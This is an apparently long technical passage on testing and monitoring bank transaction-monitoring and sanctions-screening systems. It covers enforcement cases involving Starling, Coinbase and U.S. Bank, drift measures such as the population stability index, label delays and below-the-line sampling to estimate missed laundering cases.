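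Rules applied to a payment type may still miss suspicious activity if they were designed for another type. TD Bank applied some existing rules to Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, but it had designed them for wire transfers. One raised an alert only when a personal account received at least $10,000 in five business days. Zelle customers could send at most $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, and the bank's Zelle payments averaged about $250. The bank expected these rules to raise fewer than ten alerts a month. A tester can find such a mismatch by asking what a launderer using the product would plausibly do and whether any rule would raise an alert.

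### Checking the sanctions lists

Sanctions screening also depends on a list of names, which needs its own reconciliation. Each day, the bank compares its copy with the government's current file, entry by entry, including aliases and dates of birth. It also measures how long a new name takes to move from the official list into live screening, and how soon the software then checks existing customers against it. If the bank screens customers only every 14 days, a customer added to the list the day after a run can go unnoticed for almost two weeks.

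A complete sanctions list is of little use if the software checks customers against only a small part of it. In September 2024, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Starling, an app-based bank, £28,959,426. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a wrong setting meant that from July 2017 to January 2023 Starling checked individual customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the list, those with UK citizenship or residence. At least one sanctioned person opened an account. The fine also covered a separate failure, in which Starling opened 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

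Starling found the fault when its compliance and risk staff reviewed its sanctions screening from end to end. They noticed that the system had produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers in seven months, although the bank had about 3.5 million active customers. Starling had no routine reports on alert volumes, so nobody had been in a position to notice earlier. It also had no formal method for testing the system, at launch or afterwards.

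Counting the names on the list might not have revealed the fault, because it affected how the software matched customers with the list. The system ignored 3,049 of the 3,088 names on the full list, so submitting a test customer with a name drawn at random from it would have had a 98.7% chance of exposing the fault. However, a tester who chose a well-known British name might have seen an alert and concluded that the system was working.

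The FCA had told Starling as early as March 2021 that the bank was screening only against people with links to the UK, contrary to the bank's own policy. Starling had accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to the UK without the authorities' knowledge, and gave little reason for doing so. As at TD Bank, the narrow coverage was partly known long before it was fixed.

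### Submitting test transactions and names

A test transaction is an invented payment that must produce an alert. The tester enters it as early in the chain as possible, so it passes through the same feeds and conversions as a real one. The invented bank could create a test customer who makes two cash deposits of $9,500 and then sends $9,000 abroad. If no alert appears, the tester checks each stage to find where the payment disappeared. The bank has to mark the records so no money leaves and nobody reports the test customer to the authorities.

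The bank needs to test each rule on every channel and record format, because the same rule can work for wires and fail for instant payments. It also needs to test amounts just above and just below each threshold. The tests should include payments that must not produce an alert, because a system that alerts on everything would otherwise pass. For sanctions screening, the test names should include misspellings, reversed names and different transliterations, and the bank should run them through both customer and payment screening. Starling was screening payments with a tool designed for screening customers.

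Test data also has to copy the formats, punctuation and oddities of real records to catch some errors. Coinbase Europe, an Irish subsidiary of the cryptocurrency exchange, used 21 monitoring rules, five of which compared the addresses in a transaction with lists of addresses linked to crime. Because of three configuration errors, these five rules failed to check some transactions properly. According to the company, as reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, one error caused the rules to overlook addresses separated by special characters. A test with a single, neatly typed address would probably have missed this error.

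The errors affected about 31% of the firm's transactions between April 2021 and April 2022, or 30,442,437 transactions worth roughly €176 billion, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025). Coinbase Inc., the sister company that ran the system, found the first error in August 2021. The other two were found in April 2022, during a review by an outside firm. The central bank fined Coinbase Europe €21,464,734 in November 2025, and the High Court has since confirmed the fine.

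### What these cases imply for AI

The errors in the four cases were in transaction codes, blank fields, configuration and management decisions, not in a learned model. Commonwealth Bank, TD Bank and Coinbase used written rules, and Starling's fault was in the settings of its name-matching software.

A learned model depends on the same feeds, so any of these faults could affect it too, and some would be harder to notice. A rule that needs the account type may stop working when the field is blank, and the number of alerts falls. A model usually fills in a default value and still produces a score. If the invented bank's software replaces a blank country with "United States", the importer's payment abroad looks domestic and may score below the threshold.

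The results of test transactions are also harder to interpret for a model than for a rule. A tester can read a rule's conditions and work out whether an alert must follow, but a model's score depends on many inputs and may legitimately change after retraining. The tester can instead check separately that the payment arrived with the right field values and that an extreme case, which any acceptable version of the model should flag, still scores above the threshold.

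The cases do not show how often learned models fail or whether they are safer than rules, because regulators publish only faults that were found and were serious enough to punish, and banks have used rules for much longer. A bank that passes every test described here knows that its model receives the right data, but still has to find out whether the model evaluates that data well.

### Looking back after a gap

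After a bank repairs a fault, it usually has to re-examine the transactions that passed through while the fault lasted, which compliance staff call a lookback. The bank first works out when the fault began and which records it affected, then runs those records through the corrected system. Investigators review the resulting alerts, preferably starting with the riskiest, and the bank files any reports it should have filed at the time.

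If the invented bank discovers its missing instant payments after six months, it has 300,000 to re-examine. At the usual rate of two alerts per 1,000 transactions, these would produce about 600 more alerts, or 5% on top of the 12,000 it handled in the same period. The bank also has to rescore the other transactions of every customer who used the service, because the model compares each transaction with the customer's history, and those histories were incomplete for six months. A wire that looked ordinary may look suspicious once the history includes the 20 instant payments that brought the money in an hour earlier.

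The sanctions list in force on the day of a payment determines whether the bank broke the law, while the current list can reveal older links with people whom governments have since sanctioned. Starling looked for links from both before and after a person was listed. It rescreened its 3.5 million active customers in two weeks, which produced about 48,000 alerts. Its review of 3,988,143 past payments took 16 months and produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments.

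Investigation takes most of the time. Coinbase finished rescreening its 30 million transactions in August 2022, four months after correcting the last error, and identified 184,790 that needed further review. That review did not begin until May 2023 and ended in March 2025. It led to 2,708 reports of suspicious transactions, some more than three years late. The central bank could not say whether any of those transactions turned out to be criminal. Some customers whom Coinbase later removed for suspicious transactions kept their accounts in the meantime.

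## Detecting drift before outcomes are known

Even when complete data reaches a bank's model, the bank still has to check whether the model scores that data well. Some drift detectors track the model's known errors, so they have to wait for labels. Until then, the bank can compare the inputs, scores and number of alerts with those from a reference period in which the model worked. A difference shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful.

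### Choosing a reference period

Comparing each month with the month before detects sudden faults well but slow change poorly. If the invented bank's alerts grew by 3% a month, no single month would look odd, yet the number would double in two years. Comparing each month with the validation data reveals slow change, but harmless differences, such as inflation and new products, accumulate as that data ages, and the comparison may eventually trigger an alarm every month. The bank therefore makes both comparisons. It also compares farmers' payments with the same month of the previous year, because farmers buy seed every spring. Whenever the bank updates the model, it starts a new reference period, because the new version may score the same payments differently.

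The bank needs to compare inputs as well as scores, because two inputs can drift in opposite directions and leave the average score unchanged. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) make this point about credit scoring in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. They also warn that these comparisons cannot distinguish a change in the customers from a change in how the data measures them. In one of their examples, a new lender looks up everybody's credit record for a marketing campaign. This adds an enquiry to every record, so a model that treats enquiries as a sign of risk will score everyone as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

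### The population stability index

The most widely used measure is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to monitor credit scores. The bank divides the scores, or the values of one input, into bands. It works out each band's share of the transactions in both periods and then adds up one term per band:

PSI = sum of (current share − reference share) × ln(current share ÷ reference share)

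Here ln is the natural logarithm. The PSI is zero if the shares are identical. In each term, both factors are positive if the band's share rises and negative if it falls. So no term can be negative, as the risk managers' association GARP notes in *Probability of Default*, and changes in different bands cannot cancel out. Statisticians call the PSI Jeffreys divergence, according to *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little or no change, and a PSI above 0.25 (0.2 in some versions) means substantial change.

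Suppose the invented bank sorts its scores into four bands, and the top band contains the transactions that raise alerts.

| Score band | Reference share | Current share | Difference | ln(current ÷ reference) | Contribution (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 78% | −0.020 | −0.025 | 0.0005 |
| Medium | 15% | 16% | +0.010 | +0.065 | 0.0006 |
| High | 4.8% | 5.6% | +0.008 | +0.154 | 0.0012 |
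| Alert | 0.2% | 0.4% | +0.002 | +0.693 | 0.0014 |
| PSI | | | | | about 0.004 |

Alerts have doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, but the PSI is far below 0.1. This is because the formula multiplies the change in each band's share of transactions by the logarithm of its new share divided by its old share. That logarithm is 0.69 for any band that doubles, but the alert band's share rose by only 0.2 percentage points, so the band contributes 0.0014. A band that doubled from 20% to 40% would contribute 0.14 and exceed the lower limit of 0.1 on its own.

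If the alert band grew and the others shrank in proportion, the PSI would not reach 0.1 until the bank had about 36,000 alerts a month. If a fault instead cut alerts from 2,000 to 200 a month, the PSI would again be only about 0.004.

This matters less in credit scoring, where a lender's decisions often affect a large share of applicants, whereas a transaction monitoring model affects only the top 0.2%. Analysts also often choose bands of equal size, which makes the problem worse. With ten equal bands, alerts would make up 2% of the top band, and 2,000 more alerts would produce a PSI of about 0.00004. Restricting the calculation to the top two bands in the table raises the PSI only to 0.014.

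The simplest remedy is to count the alerts. The bank's plan already sets an upper limit of 2,300 a month, but the bank can check the count daily. An average day brings about 67 alerts, with a standard deviation of about 8 if alerts are independent, so a day with 133 would stand out immediately. The bank should then break the count down by payment type, customer group and country. Covariate drift is the likely cause if most of the extra alerts concern the farmers, but if most have a blank country field, the fault is probably in the feed. Counting transactions that score just below the threshold also helps, because a small rise in scores would turn them into alerts.

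Du Pisanie and colleagues also describe the largest relative change in any band as a measure. In the example it is 100%, because the alert band doubled. The bank sets its own limit, with a stricter one for models whose errors cost more. However, small bands vary a lot by chance. In a band with 20 expected transactions, a change of 22% is only one standard deviation, so the bank should merge very small bands before calculating this measure.

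### Where the usual limits come from

Du Pisanie and colleagues attribute the limits of 0.1 and 0.25 to a text by Lewis. GARP gives the same limits, while *Metric Hub* and the software company Minitab, in *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, use 0.1 and 0.2. The choice between 0.2 and 0.25 seems to be habit. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that banks use these limits without considering how often the limits produce false alarms or miss real shifts.

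Yurdakul and Naranjo later showed that, if nothing has changed, a rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard distribution for sums of squared chance errors. The PSI that chance produces therefore depends on the number of transactions and the number of bands. For the invented bank, with four bands and a million transactions in each period, chance would push the PSI above 0.000016 in only one month in 20. The example's PSI of 0.004 is about 240 times that, so the shift is far too large to be chance, even though it is negligible by the rule of thumb.

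A small model has the opposite problem. Suppose a model for charity accounts scores 200 payments a month, and the bank compares them with 200 earlier ones in ten equal bands. Even if nothing has changed, the PSI will exceed 0.1 in about a third of months. (Minitab states that the PSI tends to rise with sample size, but in a stable population it falls, because chance differences shrink.)

A fixed limit is still useful as a rough guide, since a bank cares more about the size of a shift than about its statistical significance. Minitab advises users to consider changing the limits according to how well they correspond to the model's performance. The invented bank could review past months whose labels have since arrived and check which PSI values coincided with a fall in precision.

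### Statistical tests and false alarms

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does not require choosing bands. For every possible score, it compares the share of transactions at or below that score in the two periods and takes the largest gap. The bank then calculates the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. In the example, 80% of transactions used to fall in the low band and 78% do now, a gap of 2 percentage points. The share below the alert threshold has gone from 99.8% to 99.6%, a gap of only 0.2 points.

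With a million transactions in each period, any gap above about 0.23 points is significant at the 1% level. The test would detect the shift in the example, but mainly because of the change in low scores. If alerts had doubled and the other scores had stayed almost the same, the gap would have been 0.2 points, slightly too small to be significant.

With samples this large, the test also reacts to changes that do not matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a lender whose customers go from 50% to 50.5% male, with 100,000 customers in each sample. The test puts the probability of such a gap arising by chance at 0.15%, so it rejects stability, although few practitioners would care about the change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that when Eck and colleagues monitored working supply-chain models, all their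 KS tests were highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

As with the bank's monthly limits, more tests mean more false alarms, and testing every input daily adds many more. Suppose the fraud model has 200 inputs and the bank tests each one daily at the 1% level, meaning each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The bank can then expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day, or 60 in a 30-day month. If each takes an hour to investigate, staff spend 60 hours a month on them. If the inputs are independent, 87% of days have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Related inputs tend to set off false alarms together, so more days have none and others have more, but the average is still two a day.

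Dividing the 1% level by the number of tests, so that each test uses 0.005%, keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 1%, but the bank will miss more of the smaller real changes. It could instead react only when the same input sets off an alarm two days in a row. This rule delays the response by one day and, if the days are independent, produces a false alarm about once every 50 days. The bank should also set a minimum size of change for each input and ignore anything smaller, even if it is statistically significant.

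Statisticians have also developed sequential tests that allow for repeated checking. Each day, the bank multiplies a running score by a measure of that day's evidence of drift. If nothing has changed, the chance that the score ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, however often the bank checks. Solozobov uses a rough version of this method.

The bank can test what its alarms miss by deliberately introducing errors into a copy of its own data. For example, it can blank the country field in 5% of last month's payments and see which alarms go off.

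### Estimating performance from the model's confidence

Some models produce a probability that a transaction is bad. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match the real frequencies, so that about 15% of the transactions it rates at 15% turn out to be bad. The bank can then estimate precision and recall without labels. It adds up the probabilities of its 2,000 alerts. If they total 300, it expects 300 bad cases among them, a precision of 15%. It then adds up the probabilities of the 998,000 transactions without alerts. If they total 100, it expects 100 missed cases and a recall of 75%. Solozobov describes confidence-based performance estimation, NannyML's version of this method, as the main open-source approach to measuring performance without labels.

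The method estimates recall without extra investigations, but the estimate depends on tiny probabilities that are hard to check. The transactions without alerts have an average estimated probability of about 0.01%. If the true average is 0.03%, the model has missed 300 cases, and its recall is 50%.

Because fraud is rare, developers often give fraudulent examples extra weight in training, and the model then greatly overestimates the probability of fraud. The bank has to correct these probabilities before adding them up.

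Calibration can also fail later. Suppose that each month customers make 20,000 transfers of around $600 from long-standing student accounts, and the model gives each a 0.01% probability of being bad, which implies two bad transfers. Launderers then start renting such accounts and send 200 payments through them. The model gives these payments the same 0.01% because they look like the others. The bank's estimate of recall therefore stays at 75%, but the model now misses 300 cases instead of 100, and its true recall is 50%.

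This makes the method least reliable when the bank most needs it, and Solozobov notes that its estimates are typically too optimistic. Covariate drift can also cause errors, because a model whose probabilities were right on average for the bank's old customers may be wrong about farmers if its training data included very few of them.

### Why the inputs may show nothing

Comparing inputs would not have revealed the rented student accounts either. The 200 extra payments raise the number of such transfers from 20,000 to 20,200. Chance variation has a standard deviation of about 141 (the square root of 20,000), so an increase of 200 would not stand out. Crime makes up such a small share of payments that criminals can change their methods considerably without visibly affecting the overall distribution.

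If the distribution of inputs, P(X), stays exactly the same, no method based on inputs alone can detect a change in P(Y|X), the relationship between inputs and outcomes. A bank calculates every measure described so far, including the scores, the number of alerts and the model's confidence, from the inputs by a fixed procedure. If P(X) is unchanged, each measure therefore has the same distribution as before, and more data or a more sensitive test does not help.

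The same argument applies to comparing two models. Solozobov considers disagreement between models the most promising sign of evasion by criminals, and reports that the payment company Adyen runs "ghost" models in the background to detect divergence. But if neither model changes, their disagreement also depends only on the inputs. The comparison can reveal this kind of drift only if the bank has retrained one of the models on recent labels, which means the method still needs labels.

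Criminals make this kind of drift likely because they have a reason to look ordinary. Inflation or a new product also changes customers' payments, but not in response to what the model flags. A fraudster often learns within seconds that a bank has refused a payment, and can try again with a smaller amount or an older account until the model rates a payment as safe and it goes through. Launderers learn more slowly, when a bank asks about their business or closes their account, but they can adapt in the same way.

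Perfect imitation is difficult, however, and a large automated attack will usually change the number or pattern of payments. Solozobov suggests that in transaction monitoring, attacks typically change the inputs as well, so input checks may be enough, but he offers no data. He also reviews a method that counts the cases close to the model's decision boundary, where the model is least certain. This method works if new kinds of crime fall near the boundary, but a criminal who has learned which transactions the model classifies as safe will avoid that region.

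For fraud, the bank can use the labels that arrive early. If 40% of fraud reports usually arrive within 14 days of the payment, and payments from the first week of March produce 60 reports in that time, the bank can expect about 150 in total and compare that figure with earlier weeks. The estimate will be wrong if customers start reporting fraud faster or more slowly. Fraud that customers notice quickly may also differ from the rest. The bank has no such reports for laundering, so it depends on below-the-line testing.

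### How the alarms have performed

People who know the data can judge drift alarms, as they did in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019), a paper from the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Its system, SAMM, compares about half a day's scores with those of the preceding three days, using a measure similar to the PSI. It raises an alarm if the difference is larger than 95% of earlier differences. It then trains a second model to distinguish the recent transactions from the earlier ones, and lists the 100 that stand out most. An analyst can then check whether these come from an attack or, for instance, from a sale on a popular product.

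The study used five datasets with more than 22 million online payments from a transport company and an online retailer. Data scientists who worked with this data rated 100 reports on a scale from 1 to 5. SAMM produced 52 of them after alarms and 48 from quiet periods, mixed in for comparison. The raters were significantly more confident that the alarm reports showed a real event (p = 0.037), but they did not see significantly clearer patterns in them (p = 0.22).

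The alarms did better at the transport company than at the retailer, where the difference in confidence was not significant (p = 0.37). A new fraud model had gone live at the retailer during the period and shifted the scores, and Pinto and colleagues suspect that the lower alarm threshold they used there caused more false alarms. At both companies, raters distinguished alarms from quiet periods better after seeing a chart of how much the difference in scores shrank without the listed transactions. But the chart comes from SAMM's own calculations, so it partly revealed whether SAMM had raised an alarm. Nobody compared the alarms with confirmed fraud, so the study does not show how many attacks SAMM missed.

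Researchers can also test a monitoring method by altering data in known ways and seeing which changes set off an alarm. Solozobov, an independent researcher working alone, did this in two papers in April 2026. For the fraud paper, he used a public dataset of 590,540 online payments made over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then monitored 52 inputs, the scores and the model's uncertainty over the next five 30-day periods, while simulating label delays of 30 to 180 days. When he added random noise to three inputs, his method detected the change in all five periods, whether or not he also altered some labels. It detected nothing when he altered only the labels, relabelling more and more frauds as legitimate until the apparent fraud rate was 0.2%.

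The zero was guaranteed because the method never uses the labels. It illustrates the mathematical limit but does not measure how often real drift takes this form. The perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds. The noise pushed the PSI of the inputs to between 12.9 and 15.1, at least 50 times the usual limit. Solozobov also counted a change as detected if his overall score differed from the score for an unaltered copy of the same data, and a bank has no such copy.

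In this experiment, the size of the alarm was a very poor guide to how much the model's performance had fallen. Solozobov measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. In the first period with noise, F1 was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without it, so the change that set off the alarm was harmless. By the fifth period, F1 was 0.123 with the noise and 0.008 with the altered labels, which set off no alarm, compared with 0.142 without either.

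For the credit paper, Solozobov used 1.37 million loans made through Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. He trained a model on the 2008 loans and left it unchanged. The PSI of the inputs exceeded 0.5 in every later year even before he added artificial drift, and from 2012 all four of his monitors were over their limits every year. Adding artificial drift changed the overall alarm level only in 2011. A lender would normally update its model more often, but the result shows how an old reference period can make an alarm useless. In both papers, he set the limits and weights himself and used only simple models, so other researchers would need to repeat the work before a bank relied on his figures.

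Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), at Mastercard, tried to predict the harm directly in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*. Their system, PRODEM, adds a second, more complex model that learns from the fraud model's past mistakes and estimates the probability that the fraud model is wrong about each new case. PRODEM raises an alarm if, for example, the estimated number of false positives rises by more than 25%, or the estimated share of fraud caught, by value, falls by more than 25%.

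PRODEM was tested on two private datasets, each covering nine months. One contains over 3 million card transactions a month and the other about 5 million accounts. The fraud model was trained on the first two months and a second model on the third month, leaving six months for testing. PRODEM raised an alarm in the fourth test month on both datasets, while the KS test and three other methods did so in the fifth or sixth.

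PRODEM estimated false positives fairly well. In the transaction data, they rose by 201% over the test period, and PRODEM estimated a 170% rise. It was less accurate on missed fraud. The share of fraud caught, by value, fell by 55.6% in the transaction data, but PRODEM estimated 34.1%. In the account data, the share fell by 32.4%, but PRODEM estimated 51.3%.

The lead of a month or two may be smaller in practice. The second model needs labels for the third month, and Sethi and colleagues put the usual delay at one to six months. With a six-month delay, a bank could not have trained it on complete labels until the test was nearly over. Surprisingly, the KS test did not signal drift until the sixth month, even though it easily reacts to trivial changes in samples of this size. The fraud model deteriorated in both datasets, so the test does not show how often PRODEM would raise a false alarm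 about a healthy model. Because PRODEM is trained on past mistakes, it would probably miss a new type of fraud that looks like ordinary spending.

All of these studies used stored data, and published tests on live financial systems seem to be very rare. The closest is *Mind the Gap*, which concerns Meta's systems for detecting customers who will not pay. These systems use early signals after a transaction as temporary labels, and a trial on live traffic produced a statistically significant improvement in revenue. However, the trial tested a way to train models while labels are late, not drift alarms. A bank could test drift alarms on its own system by recording each one on the day it goes off and, once the labels for that period arrive, checking whether the model had become worse. It would also check a sample of periods without alarms.

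## Measuring errors when only alerted cases are investigated

A drift alarm means that a model may have got worse, but the bank has to count the model's errors to find out. This is difficult because labels arrive late and investigators rarely examine the 998,000 transactions without alerts. Waiting solves only the delay, because a laundering case that nobody investigates never gets a label.

### Where labels come from

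Labels from different sources arrive at different speeds and contain different errors. The delays below for fraud investigations and customers' reports come from Tax and colleagues' figures for online retail.

| Source | Usual delay | Bad cases it leaves out | Good cases it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's fraud report | Days to weeks | Charges that nobody notices; payments the bank blocked | Purchases the customer has forgotten or falsely denies |
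| Chargeback (reversal of a disputed card payment) | Weeks to months, up to the card issuer's deadline | Fraud that the customer never disputes | Disputes about faulty or missing goods |
| Investigator's decision | Minutes to days for fraud, often weeks for laundering | Well-hidden crime; cases without an alert | Odd but lawful behaviour |
| Filed suspicious activity report | In the US, generally up to 30 or 60 days after detection | Cases that investigators wrongly closed | Reports filed out of caution |
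| Feedback from police or prosecutors | Months to years, if it comes at all | Nearly all cases | Probably few |

The bank has to state which label it used whenever it quotes precision or recall. If investigators escalate 300 of the 2,000 alerts but the bank files reports on only 240, precision is 15% when the label is escalation and 12% when it is a filed report. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, suggests in *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* that banks review their past reports and separate the well-founded ones from the defensive ones. It wants banks to use the results in training new models and in setting the criteria for accepting them.

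Blocked payments need a different remedy because their true outcomes stay hidden. Tax and colleagues describe using a control group, a random share of payments that the firm always approves. Suppose the invented bank's fraud model blocks 5,000 payments a month and the bank lets a random 100 of them through. If 40 are fraudulent, about 40% of the blocks are justified (with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 50%), and the bank is refusing about 3,000 honest payments a month. At $200 per payment, letting the 40 fraudulent payments through costs $8,000 a month.

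The bank can reduce the cost by mostly releasing small payments, or those where the model is least certain, but it then has to weight each result to reflect that payment's chance of release. It cannot do any of this with sanctions matches, because releasing a payment to a sanctioned person is illegal.

### Why the latest month looks better than it was

A bank usually confirms the frauds it caught within days, while customers take weeks to report the ones it missed. Recall calculated too early is therefore too high. In the example below, the fraud model catches 300 of January's 500 frauds, but only 250 of April's 500. Customers have reported 30% of each month's missed frauds by the end of that month, 65% a month later and all of them after three months.

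| Month of payment | Recall calculated at month-end | One month later | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 300/360 = 83% | 300/430 = 70% | 300/500 = 60% |
| April | 250/325 = 77% | 250/413 = 61% | 250/500 = 50% |

The model got worse by 10 percentage points between January and April, but a manager who compares April's 77% on 30 April with January's final 60% will think it improved by 17. Comparing April's 77% with January's figure at the same age, 83%, would have shown the decline immediately, provided that customers report fraud as quickly as before.

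For laundering alerts, early figures can err in the opposite direction, because investigators close the easy cases first and take longer over suspicious ones. By 10 April they might have closed 1,200 of March's alerts as harmless and judged 60 suspicious. Precision among the decided cases would be under 5%, although the final figure will be 15%.

In back-testing, the bank applies a model to past months and compares its scores with the outcomes, using only months whose labels have matured. To set the waiting period, it looks at older months and finds the age by which, say, 95% of the eventual labels had arrived. This is easier with chargebacks, since no more can arrive after the deadline. When the bank back-tests the model in use, it should use the scores recorded at the time, because recalculated scores may reflect information that nobody had when the payment was made.

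This is also a danger when the bank back-tests a new model. If the data include a field for accounts the bank has closed, a model will learn that closed accounts were often suspicious and will seem very accurate. It would be useless in practice, because the bank closes the account after the investigation. The Dutch Banking Association warns of a similar problem when the same customer appears in both the training data and the test data. The model may then recognise the customer instead of the behaviour, so all of a customer's transactions belong in the same set. The association also recommends repeating the calculation on many random subsamples to show how much the result depends on which cases are included.

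### Recall among known cases

Back-testing cannot recover the cases that nobody found. The Wolfsberg Group defines recall as the share of all *known* instances of suspicious activity that the model identifies. The Dutch Banking Association uses the term "partial recall" for a similar measure, the share of previously reported cases that a new model also detects.

This can be very different from true recall. Suppose the invented bank tests a replacement for its monitoring model on the past year's 3,600 suspicious cases, and the replacement alerts on 3,420 of them. Its partial recall is 95%. But if the old model found only 23% of all suspicious cases, and the replacement finds none of the rest, its true recall is 22%. Its true recall could also be much higher if it finds cases the old model missed. The test can't show which is true, because the cases the old model missed are unlabeled or, worse,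 counted as harmless.

The Dutch Banking Association gives 95% as an example recall target for a bank with enough good labels, but does not report any bank's measured recall. A bank that quotes such a figure for a money laundering detection model in use is probably describing recall among known cases.

Both associations argue that a new model need not find every case its predecessor found. The Dutch Banking Association calls "no SAR left behind" an unrealistic standard for suspicious activity reports (SARs), and the Wolfsberg Group thinks many old reports were of low quality. They have a point, since a model required to reproduce every defensive report would also have to reproduce the false alarms. But banks save money when they investigate fewer alerts, so the associations' claim that the lost reports were worthless should be checked. The Wolfsberg Group itself recommends examining the quality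 of the reports that only the old system would have produced.

A bank should also sort the missed cases by type of crime. Losing 180 reports spread over 20 types is less worrying than losing all 180 reports on human trafficking. An analyst has to sort them, because the model's explanation of a low score reveals little about why the case was suspicious.

### Below-the-line testing with a random sample

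To look for unknown cases, the invented bank tests below the line as follows.

1. It lists all 998,000 of the month's transactions without an alert, after checking that the list is complete.
2. A computer draws 1,000 of them at random.
3. The bank mixes them with ordinary alerts, so that investigators do not know which cases belong to the test.
4. Investigators apply their usual standard and report anything suspicious, as the law requires.
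5. An analyst scales the result up to all 998,000 transactions and calculates the margin of error.

If the investigators find one suspicious case, the rate of one in 1,000 implies 998 missed cases and a recall of 23%, as calculated earlier.

A single case is very weak evidence, however. With one case in 1,000, the exact 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, which means between 25 and 5,550 missed cases and a recall between 92% and 5%. If the investigators had found no cases, the estimated recall would have been 100%, but the data would still have been consistent with more than 3,000 missed cases.

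The estimate improves slowly as the sample grows. To estimate the number of missed cases to within about 20%, the bank would need to find roughly 100 of them. If one in 1,000 investigations finds a missed case, that takes 100,000 investigations, or 50 months of work for a team that handles 2,000 alerts a month. The Dutch Banking Association therefore considers simple random sampling often impractical for models that generate alerts.

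Banks also tend to save time on sampled cases, for instance by not contacting the customer. The association warns that the resulting labels are not equivalent to those from full investigations. If the importer could have explained her payment in a phone call, a reviewer who doesn't call her might wrongly count it as a missed case. The bank can estimate the effect by giving some sampled cases both a quick and a full review.

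### Sampling just below the threshold

The bank can find more missed cases for the same effort by sampling where they are likely to be. It next samples 1,000 of the 48,000 transactions that score just below the alert threshold. Investigators find ten suspicious cases, or 1%, which implies about 480 among the 48,000, with a 95% interval of 230 to 880.

This sample gives the bank an upper limit on recall. If the model missed at least 230 cases in this band, its recall is at most 300/530, or 57%, compared with an upper limit of 92% from the random sample. But this sample does not give a lower limit, because it excludes the 950,000 transactions with lower scores. Two more samples show how much recall depends on those transactions.

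| Score band | Transactions | Investigated | Suspicious | Estimated missed cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, just below the threshold | 48,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 480 | 230–880 |
| Medium | 150,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 150 | 4–830 |
| Low | 800,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0–2,900 |

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low band, where investigators found nothing. To avoid investigating many thousands of these transactions, the bank can plot the share of suspicious cases against the score, both above and just below the threshold, and extrapolate the curve to lower scores. The Dutch Banking Association finds this method promising but says it depends on statistical assumptions and needs more work.

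The main assumption is that suspicious cases keep getting rarer as scores fall. Launderers who have learned what gets a low score from the model can make this assumption false. If the 200 payments through rented student accounts all score in the low band, the curve will not reveal them, and a random sample of 1,000 from that band has only a 22% chance of including even one.

A targeted sample works better if the bank already has a suspicion. Suppose a police bulletin mentions rented student accounts. If 20,200 transfers a month fit the description and about 1% of them are bad, a sample of 500 would probably contain about five bad ones. The result would apply only to these transfers, and the bank would not have thought to draw the sample without the bulletin.

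Banks that use a model to close alerts can measure its errors more easily, because closed alerts are fewer than unflagged payments and more often suspicious. Suppose the model closes 3,000 of 5,000 alerts from older rules, and investigators find three suspicious cases in a random sample of 300 closed alerts. The bank can estimate that the model wrongly closed about 30, with an interval of 6 to 87. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (Hong Kong Monetary Authority, 2024) describes a bank that checks samples this way and tracks the percentage of alerts its model wrongly discounts. The check does not cover payments that the older rules never flagged.

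### Testing a different threshold

Some regulators use the term "below-the-line testing" for a related exercise. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021) defines above-the-line and below-the-line testing as raising and lowering a rule's thresholds in a test environment and measuring how the output changes. The aim is to choose a better threshold rather than to estimate recall.

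Raising the threshold is easy to evaluate because investigators have already judged the alerts that would disappear. If only two of the 200 lowest-scoring alerts were suspicious, the bank could free a tenth of its investigators' time but would miss two suspicious cases a month. To evaluate a lower threshold, somebody has to investigate the new cases. In the earlier example, only 50 of the 2,000 additional alerts (2.5%) were suspicious.

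The banks that HKMA reviewed generally repeated their system reviews every 12 to 24 months, and some also did so after alerts surged or a new criminal method appeared.

### What U.S. Bank found below the line

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* on U.S. Bank, which the bank's parent company accepted in a 2018 deferred prosecution agreement, describes how the bank limited its alerts. The bank's software scored each transaction monthly, but the bank had set it to produce a fixed number of alerts, which it cut from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009. It also capped the alerts from the six rules that usually produced the most. Counting alerts is the simplest check for drift, but it doesn't work when the number is fixed, because the count stays the same even if suspicious activity doubles.

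Every month, staff investigated a few cases that fell less than 10% outside the threshold. By October 2009 they had tested 47 and filed reports on 17. The compliance officer's memo to his superior gave the rate as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%. The 95% interval runs from about 23% to 51%, so the result was clear enough to act on even with so few cases. Small samples are a problem mainly when suspicious cases are rare.

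The results had not improved by November 2011, when the employee in charge of the tests said that between 30% and 80% of the cases tested under four rules over the previous year had led to reports. Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but did not have enough investigators. The bank instead stopped the tests in about April 2012.

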